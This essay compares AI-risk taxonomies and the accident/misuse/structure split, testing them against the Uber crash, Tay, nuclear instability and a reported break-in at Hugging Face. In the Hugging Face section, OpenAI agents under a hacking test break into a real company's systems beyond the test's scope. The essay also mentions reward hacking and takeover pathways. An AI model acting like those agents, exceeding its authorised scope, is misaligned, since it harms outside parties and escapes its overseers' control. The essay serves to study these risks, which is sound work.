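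The other system came from Volvo, which made the car. Uber's cars switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right that a brake Uber had disabled could probably have prevented the death, even though Uber's software hadn't recognised the danger in time.

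Their account of the motive is harder to confirm, because the NTSB gives technical reasons for both decisions. Uber limited its own system's braking because false alarms could cause sudden, unnecessary manoeuvres. It switched off Volvo's system because both companies' radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to prioritise between conflicting brake commands. The NTSB's conclusions don't list competition or pressure from management among the causes.

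The evidence for pressure comes from Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former Uber employees and reviewed internal documents in 2018. The employees said the self-driving unit was far behind its rivals and trying to catch up. The unit's leaders feared Uber's new chief executive would close it and were planning a demonstration ride to impress him. In November 2017, a planning document for a separate year-end demonstration set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard.

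The timing suggests a connection, but the engineers said their reason was safety. They thought a sudden manoeuvre could cause a crash if the operator didn't take over and other drivers weren't paying attention. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Business Insider concluded only that the decision may have been partly meant to please the boss. It also reported that the chief executive and the head of the unit played down the article when an employee later asked about it. Competition is a plausible motive, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe stated it more firmly than this evidence supports.

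Other decisions better support their structural reading. In autumn 2017, Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. In less than a year, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The unit had no safety department, Arizona didn't review companies' safety plans before testing, and federal safety reports were voluntary.

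Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, and Uber admitted in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to settle which system's brake commands took priority. There was a real technical obstacle to using both systems, but Uber could have removed it earlier.

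Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk is whether changing one agent would leave the risk about the same. A more attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg, so one agent made the difference in this crash. But another operator doing the same monotonous job alone would also have been likely to lose concentration, so replacing one operator would have made little difference to the risk over thousands of trips. A classification of the crash can therefore reasonably differ from a classification of Uber's test programme.

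The vice chairman of the NTSB rejected the word "accident" because he considered the crash "predictable and avoidable". If misuse includes any unethical use of AI, the operator's behaviour might also count as misuse, and the crash would then fit all three categories of the 2019 split.

The race model also offers a possible explanation. When each team knows only its own capability, the least capable teams take the fewest precautions, which matches Business Insider's description of a company trying to catch up. But each team in the model has a single safety level, so decisions about brakes and operators can't be separated, and the model includes no regulator or safety department that could have corrected either.

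### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Some users deliberately sent it racist and abusive messages. Tay began posting similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Tay fits three cells of Yampolskiy's table. Users deliberately fed it harmful material after deployment, and Microsoft made a mistake before deployment by releasing a system that they could manipulate so easily. Yampolskiy also expected that an AI learning from bad examples might become socially inappropriate, like a person raised by wolves, and he put this among the internal causes after deployment. He published the table before Tay existed, so this counts as a success for it. But the classification depends heavily on which part of the story someone chooses.

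The timeline of failures includes Tay, even though the timeline's rules exclude deliberate harm. The entry makes sense only if the failure was Microsoft's design, which should have handled the users' behaviour. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, the closest event is an adversary interfering with an attempt to train an AI towards good goals. That event involves a superintelligence rather than a chatbot, but the cause is similar.

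Turchin and Denkenberger's columns divide the case differently. The users' abuse comes closest to human terror, although they wanted to cause offence rather than kill anyone, and Microsoft's lack of foresight was human error. The column for an AI aligned with malevolent people is a weaker fit, because it is for an AI with some agency of its own and Tay only imitated messages from the people who abused it.

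Under the 2019 split, Tay was both misuse and an accident. Blocking abusive users would address the misuse, and designing a chatbot that doesn't learn from them would address the accident. The redesign seems better, because other users could easily have replaced any who were blocked. Even though the abusive users were replaceable, the case doesn't seem structural, because Microsoft could have prevented the problem by itself if it had been more careful.

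### Nuclear forces that seem vulnerable

The nuclear case is hypothetical. A country might escalate first in a crisis if it feared that AI could help a rival find its missiles and submarines.

A war could start if the threatened country merely believed that its forces could be found, even if its rival wasn't planning an attack. An AI that couldn't track submarines reliably might therefore still cause a war if the threatened country overestimated it.

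Six of the eight older schemes have no place for this case. None of the causes in Yampolskiy's table made the AI dangerous. The armed forces built it on purpose, but his "on purpose" column covers systems meant to do harm or commit crimes, and this one might only watch the sea. Militaries appear on the list of malevolent builders, but as builders seeking dominance, and this scenario can happen even if both countries have defensive aims.

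The timeline of failures includes the Soviet early-warning system that falsely reported an attack in 1983, because that system malfunctioned. An accurate surveillance system could be just as dangerous, but the timeline would leave it out because nothing failed. The race model also leaves this scenario out. It counts a working AI as a success for the winner, even though the danger here comes from the AI working.

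Turchin and Denkenberger came closest. Their table lists a decisive strategic advantage gained through narrow AI in the column for people who take "rational" risks, and AI that helps develop other weapons of mass destruction in the column for AI without agency. Both entries cover the technology but not the fear it creates. Their explanation of the column for interacting agents does cover that fear, because in an arms race each side can act sensibly and still make everyone less safe. However, none of the column's five examples describes this situation, so a reader would have to infer it from the explanation.

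The typology of s-risks classifies the case as "agential" because a country that strikes first acts on purpose. But that puts a frightened government in the same category as a sadist. The 2019 split handles the case best, which isn't surprising, because the case was used to explain why a third category was needed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Many of them worked together to break into a real company's systems, which were not part of the test. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this.

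This case fits most naturally in Yampolskiy's table as a mistake before deployment, because OpenAI hadn't made the agents respect the limits of the test. His warning about groups of safe AIs may also apply, although it isn't clear that each agent would have been safe alone.

Barrett and Baum's tree is about superintelligence, but it fits this case surprisingly well. The case met four of the tree's six conditions for catastrophe on a small scale: containment failed, people had failed to give the agents safe goals, the agents didn't correct those goals themselves, and nothing deterred them. The other two conditions concern a takeoff to superintelligence, so under this tree the agents' limited capability kept the break-in from becoming a disaster.

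Sotala's map also fits, since it has options for escape, for several AIs and for skill at cyberwarfare without general superiority. Turchin and Denkenberger would probably have put the agents in the column for AI that doesn't share human values, but no row suits them. The rows for rebellion and escape belong to "young" AI, which is already improving itself, and the agents got out of control before that stage.

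The 2019 split puts the break-in under accidents because OpenAI didn't intend it. The race model might add competition as a cause if it had led OpenAI to take fewer precautions, but the break-in alone doesn't show whether it did.

### What the older schemes anticipated

The older schemes covered deliberate harm well. Tay's users did roughly what Yampolskiy had described as people supplying an AI with bad information. The list of malevolent builders covers none of the four cases, because the people who did harm on purpose used somebody else's AI. Yampolskiy's table does cover such people, since it has a separate cell for deliberate harm after deployment.

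The schemes also account for danger before release. Uber hadn't put its cars on sale, and OpenAI was still testing its agents. Yampolskiy's row for the period before deployment covers both cases, and the fault tree and Sotala's map treat confinement during development as a safeguard that can fail. The schemes are less clear that testing itself can expose the public to danger. In most of Yampolskiy's examples, a fault enters the system before deployment and does harm later. Uber was testing on a public road, so Herzberg faced the same danger as she would have from a finished product.

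Several schemes recognised harm from interacting agents. Yampolskiy mentioned it in one sentence, Sotala made the number of AIs a dimension of his map, and Turchin and Denkenberger gave it a column. The race model described how interaction can make people less careful. But the agents in the Hugging Face case were AIs working together, while those in the nuclear case are governments that fear each other. A single category for interaction would group the two cases, even though stopping AIs from communicating would do nothing in the nuclear case.

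### What they lacked

The most important thing these schemes lack is a place for institutions and incentives as causes. Uber's bonuses, its missing safety department and Arizona's lack of review all made the crash more likely. Yampolskiy's table can record these causes only as somebody's mistake. Turchin and Denkenberger mentioned weak regulation and shortsighted managers when they discussed the crash, but their table has no column for either. In the race model, incentives are the main cause, but every team responds to them in the same simple way and the model has no institutions.

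A second gap is harm from systems that work as intended, as the nuclear case shows. The older schemes usually classify how an AI became dangerous or why it failed, which assumes that the fault is in the AI. Turchin and Denkenberger's columns for interacting agents and for AI without agency are partial exceptions. Both appeared in 2018, months before the 2019 split.

The schemes also handled chains of several causes poorly. Most of them give each event one place, so an analyst has to choose which cause to classify it by. The fault tree is the exception, because it can show that the brakes, the software and the operator all had to fail. But Barrett and Baum's version has no event for the management decisions that weakened several safeguards at once. An analyst who added one below each safeguard would find that the failures were much less independent than they looked.

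### Where the 2019 split does worse

Zwetsloot and Dafoe filled these gaps, but their categories lose information that the older schemes had kept, such as when the harm occurred. Under the 2019 split, a car that kills someone during a test and a finished car that does so after years on sale are both accidents. The difference matters to regulators because preventing Herzberg's death or the break-in at Hugging Face would have required rules for testing. A law that required companies to prove their products safe before selling them would not have protected Herzberg, and checks before public release would not have prevented the break-in.

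The split also doesn't distinguish what people intend from what an AI intends. An accident is behaviour that nobody intended, but it's unclear whether "nobody" includes an AI pursuing its own plan. Turchin and Denkenberger avoid this problem by using separate columns for people and AIs, and Baumann avoids it with an agential type of s-risk that covers the intentions of both.

The accident, misuse and structure split has no clear place for an AI that deliberately acts against its makers' wishes. The Hugging Face break-in and the Uber crash both count as accidents by definition, but they have little in common. Uber's software misinterpreted what was in front of it, and more accurate sensors or better predictions would have helped. OpenAI's agents understood enough to break into another company, and making them more accurate might only have made them better at breaking in.

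## Why policy and safety writing adopted accidents, misuse and structure

The accident category is so broad partly because nobody designed the 2019 split as a whole. The term "accident" came from a 2016 paper for machine-learning researchers, while a 2018 report written largely for policymakers covered malicious use. Each document listed problems it did not cover, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's third perspective, structure, includes much of what both omitted.

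### Accidents for machine-learning researchers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. It sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
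|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| The right objective is too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| The objective is right but the learning goes badly | Unsafe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
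| The objective is right but the learning goes badly | Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor |

All five problems would fit in the cell of Yampolskiy's table for mistakes made before deployment. The paper divided that cell into parts, each specific enough to become a research project. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer could penalise a robot for changing its surroundings. A simple penalty backfires because the robot would also try to prevent changes from other causes, including people's actions. A better penalty compares the robot's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box.

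Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out superintelligence. They thought accidents could be discussed without such extreme scenarios, which could lead to imprecise speculation. They placed Bostrom's institute and MIRI in a "futurist community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. They also listed six related topics they would not cover: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. "Abuse" meant using machine learning to attack people, and "policy" included the technology's economic and social consequences.

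### Misuse for policy readers

Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) addressed abuse. The report has 26 authors and grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. It defined malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

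Brundage and colleagues sorted threats by what was under attack, rather than by who was behind them, as the 2016 list of malevolent builders had done. Threats to digital security include automated hacking and personalised fraudulent emails, threats to physical security include swarms of small drones, and threats to political security include surveillance and targeted propaganda. In each domain, they expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible and change what attacks are typically like, for instance by making them harder to trace.

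The report's scope statement already contains the three parts of the 2019 split. It left unintended harm to the existing literature on AI safety and covered intentional harm. It also excluded indirect threats, such as those from mass unemployment, and threats from "the dynamic interaction between non-malicious actors". Its examples of the latter were a race in which competitors neglect safety and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act too fast. It called the excluded threats real, important and urgent, and said they needed further study.

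Dafoe co-wrote the report, as did four of the seven colleagues he and Zwetsloot thanked by name a year later. The structural perspective therefore looks like a return to the problems the report had set aside, although Dafoe and Zwetsloot don't describe it that way in their 2019 article.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew the boundary between accidents and misuse differently from Brundage and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues gave algorithmic bias as an example of *unintentional misuse*, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote of "accidental algorithmic bias", which fits their category of accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also widened misuse from attacks on security to any unethical use of AI.

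Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited introductory discussions of AI and comments by scholars and journalists to show that the division into misuse and accidents already prevailed by February 2019. The text of their article doesn't mention Yampolskiy's table or any of the other earlier taxonomies.

### Who used the earlier schemes

Two papers that apply Yampolskiy's table became available in 2019. Kristen Carlson's *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* is dated 28 February, 17 days after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. Otjacques' paper went online that November, almost two years after he defended it. Both writers were outside the institutions that led the field. Carlson worked in a hospital's neurosurgery department, and Otjacques was completing a certificate in business ethics. Carlson listed the 2018 report alongside the schemes of Yampolskiy, Turchin and Bostrom as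 another taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI.

Technical papers were more likely to use the 2016 paper. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, calls the 2016 paper a landmark and organises its discussion of AI safety around that paper's five problems instead of his eight cells. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the five problems a commonly cited taxonomy, then compares three of them with real cases to find what such frameworks miss.

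Several of the earlier schemes had appeared on online forums, including Turchin's map and Sotala's first posts on separate routes to catastrophe. But newcomers also encountered the 2019 split in their course reading. In a LessWrong discussion in January 2023, one commenter recalled first learning about structural risk from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, which was in the curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course.

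Burden and colleagues trace the field's history from Yudkowsky and Bostrom to machine learning, and their main text names none of the tables, trees or maps from 2015 to 2018. Besides misaligned AI, the existential risks they list are misuse, nuclear instability and a decline in people's ability to deliberate well. Misuse is its own category in the 2019 split, and the other two fit most easily under structure.

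Writers on security policy came to treat accidents and misuse as the standard pair of risks to look beyond. An article on the homeland-security site HSToday argues that attention must expand beyond accidents and misuse to include the decisions AI systems make for themselves. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) examines the structural risks of bringing AI rapidly into many industries.

### Explanations for the split's success

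The explanation with the most direct evidence is that the older schemes depended too much on superintelligence. The 2016 paper and the 2018 report were deliberately limited to existing or near-term technology. When Otjacques applied Yampolskiy's table to machine learning, he found real cases of deliberate harm but called the cell for AI of unknown origin futuristic. He considered harm from hardware faults very unlikely, and his two cells for internal causes still relied mainly on self-improving systems. Half of the table was therefore of little use to someone concerned about the software of 2017.

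Burden and colleagues describe a wider shift from "superintelligence" to "transformative AI", a term that refers more to a system's impact than to its intelligence. They attribute the shift partly to a recognition that some existential risks from AI don't require superintelligence. Avoiding superintelligence may have been necessary for a scheme to succeed in policy circles, but it wasn't enough. Nearly half of the examples in Turchin and Denkenberger's catalogue involved narrow AI, and their scheme didn't become standard either.

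A second explanation is that the split connects each category with a remedy and with experts officials can consult. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, people worried about misuse discuss reviewing research before publication and keeping powerful capabilities away from unethical users, and they look to fields such as biotechnology for lessons. People worried about accidents try to make systems easier to interpret and more robust, and they turn to engineers. For structural risks, Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended collective norms and institutions, developed with help from social scientists.

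The older schemes could also be linked to remedies. Carlson reviewed them and proposed eleven safety measures, many using a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter secretly. Only one measure, secure identity checks, is needed against a saboteur who impersonates an employee. But all eleven are needed for at least five other pathways, from criminal software to computerised totalitarianism, so telling those pathways apart doesn't help anyone choose a measure. Carlson found no guaranteed solution for robots that replace human workers, because the proposed measures address the design and control of AI, not the labour market.

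This supports the idea that the split was more useful for choosing remedies, but not that it succeeded for that reason. The nearest thing to direct evidence is one forum user's reason for keeping the categories, which doesn't show why most people adopted them. The user compared AI with guns, arguing that better safety procedures can prevent accidental shootings, laws and security can prevent school shootings, and better international relations can prevent wars.

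Timing may also have helped the accidents, misuse and structure split spread, but it doesn't explain why the split succeeded when other classifications didn't. Zwetsloot and Dafoe opened their article by noting that governments had announced billions of dollars in funding, held dozens of hearings and adopted nearly 20 national plans. The US Congress had created a commission on AI and national security, and the Pentagon had asked an advisory body for ethical principles. Yampolskiy's table came out in 2015, before most of this activity. But Turchin and Denkenberger's catalogue and Sotala's chapter both appeared in 2018, when demand was already high, so good timing could have helped them too.

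The authors' institutions and venues may have influenced which classification writers adopted. The 2016 paper came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The 2018 report had authors from Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, among others. The 2019 article was short, free of mathematics and published by Lawfare, a site about law and national security. Yampolskiy worked at the University of Louisville and presented his table at a technical workshop.

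Yampolskiy did, however, co-author the 2018 report with Amodei and Dafoe, and the 2016 paper cites an article he co-wrote on containing AGI. The people who shaped the split therefore probably knew of his work. He may have had little influence on how the report divided the subject, since it lists its authors in order of contribution and he is 25th of 26. It is conjecture that readers preferred the split because of its authors' prestige.

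The number of categories is the weakest explanation for the split's adoption. Three categories are easier to remember than Turchin and Denkenberger's 80 cells, but other short classifications did not become standard in policy writing. Baumann's typology of s-risks also has three main types, and Yudkowsky's division into philosophical and technical failures has two. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) became well known although it lists five problems.

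The split may also have been easier to adopt because accidents and misuse were already familiar categories by 2019. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked readers only to add a third, whereas anyone who adopted Yampolskiy's table or Sotala's map had to learn a new way of sorting. This is also conjecture, but it would explain how Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article could succeed without engaging with the older schemes, which would have had to displace terms people already used.

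### Does "accident" excuse the developers?

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who had given Amodei and colleagues detailed feedback on their 2016 paper, later asked people to stop dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse without caveats. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argued that neither word describes the most likely kind of catastrophe. In his view, "misuse" suggests a villain, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and "accident" suggests an unpredictable event and absolves the people responsible, who should have known better. He expected developers to release AI recklessly or negligently because many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

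Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" can imply more blame than "structural" does. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. Calling a problem structural suggests that no particular person or company did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that "accident" leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, even though incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

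Both can be right, because Shah was talking about blame and Krueger's answer was about remedies, and the category doesn't settle either matter. For example, an investigator can hold a manufacturer responsible for a crash and also recommend changing the rules under which all manufacturers compete.

Steven Byrnes defended a narrower distinction, between an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on and one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. He had found that newcomers assume he means the deliberate case, even after he has repeatedly explained that he means the other. Krueger accepted that the 2016 paper's use of this distinction was probably a useful simplification, but he replied that a known side effect is not an accident.

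A commenter in a related discussion posted a list of legal categories that shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose a company releases an AI system that causes a long blackout.

| Legal category | The company's state of mind | Byrnes's use of "accident" | Krueger's use of "accident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted the blackout | No | No |
| Oblique intent | It had another aim but knew a blackout would follow | Yes | No |
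| Recklessness | It knew a blackout might follow | Yes | No |
| Negligence | It should have known that a blackout might follow | Yes | No |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know | Yes | Yes |

The two definitions classify the middle three rows differently, and Krueger expected most of the danger to be in those rows. Byrnes's test is easier to apply because it only requires knowing whether the company wanted the outcome. But it groups a company that ignored a warning with one that had none, and a law against recklessness could deter only the first.

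Byrnes agreed that accidents and misuse together don't cover all existential risk. He gave the example of two countries that each use an obedient AGI to try to win a war, with humanity dying in the crossfire. Neither AGI does anything its designers didn't want, and he didn't think either country was necessarily misusing its AGI.

Some cases fit both "accident" and "misuse", such as a would-be dictator who builds an AI and loses control of it. Rob Bensinger proposed calling this an accident, because the builder's aims no longer matter once he can't achieve them. This rule works for predicting what the AI will do, but it is less helpful for prevention, since keeping AI away from would-be dictators would also have stopped the disaster.

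### Is structure a category at all?

Adding structure doesn't automatically solve these problems. In an earlier post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke, with Jess Whittlestone, had argued that structure is mainly a way of looking at risks rather than a separate group of them. Accidents and misuse can both have structural causes, as when pressure to publish research leads to the spread of a model that someone then uses for disinformation. If any risk can be viewed structurally, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the total is structural.

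Krueger recommended this post as a good primer, but he began his own by estimating that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. These positions are compatible only if he meant that incentives are an important cause of most of the risk, which leaves room for carelessness or malice to contribute to the same disaster.

Clarke later became more sceptical of the whole division. In a reply under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, he wrote that the division mostly introduces unnecessary and confusing abstraction. He argued that things go wrong because of malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of all three. Someone could call a risk misuse if it comes mostly from malintent, an accident if mostly from incompetence and structural if mostly from incentives, but he thought it was unclear what "mostly" means.

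In the Uber crash, it is difficult to say whether the operator's inattention or the company's incentives contributed more, because there is no common unit for measuring them. An investigator can still ask about each of the three causes in turn, which is how Zwetsloot and Dafoe intended their perspectives to be used.

### Variations on the split

Some later writers have changed the categories. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* discusses accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. "Arms races" is narrower than "structure" and doesn't cover unemployment. Listing misalignment separately from accidents would put the Hugging Face break-in and the Uber crash in different categories. The article on HSToday also treats AI systems with badly specified goals as a problem separate from accidents, although a wrongly specified objective was the first kind of accident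 that Amodei and colleagues described.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026, written by a large group of experts and backed by many governments, uses three categories that correspond closely to misuse, accidents and structure: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy. Loss of control appears under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability, so an AI that pursues its own plan still shares a category with one that makes a mistake.
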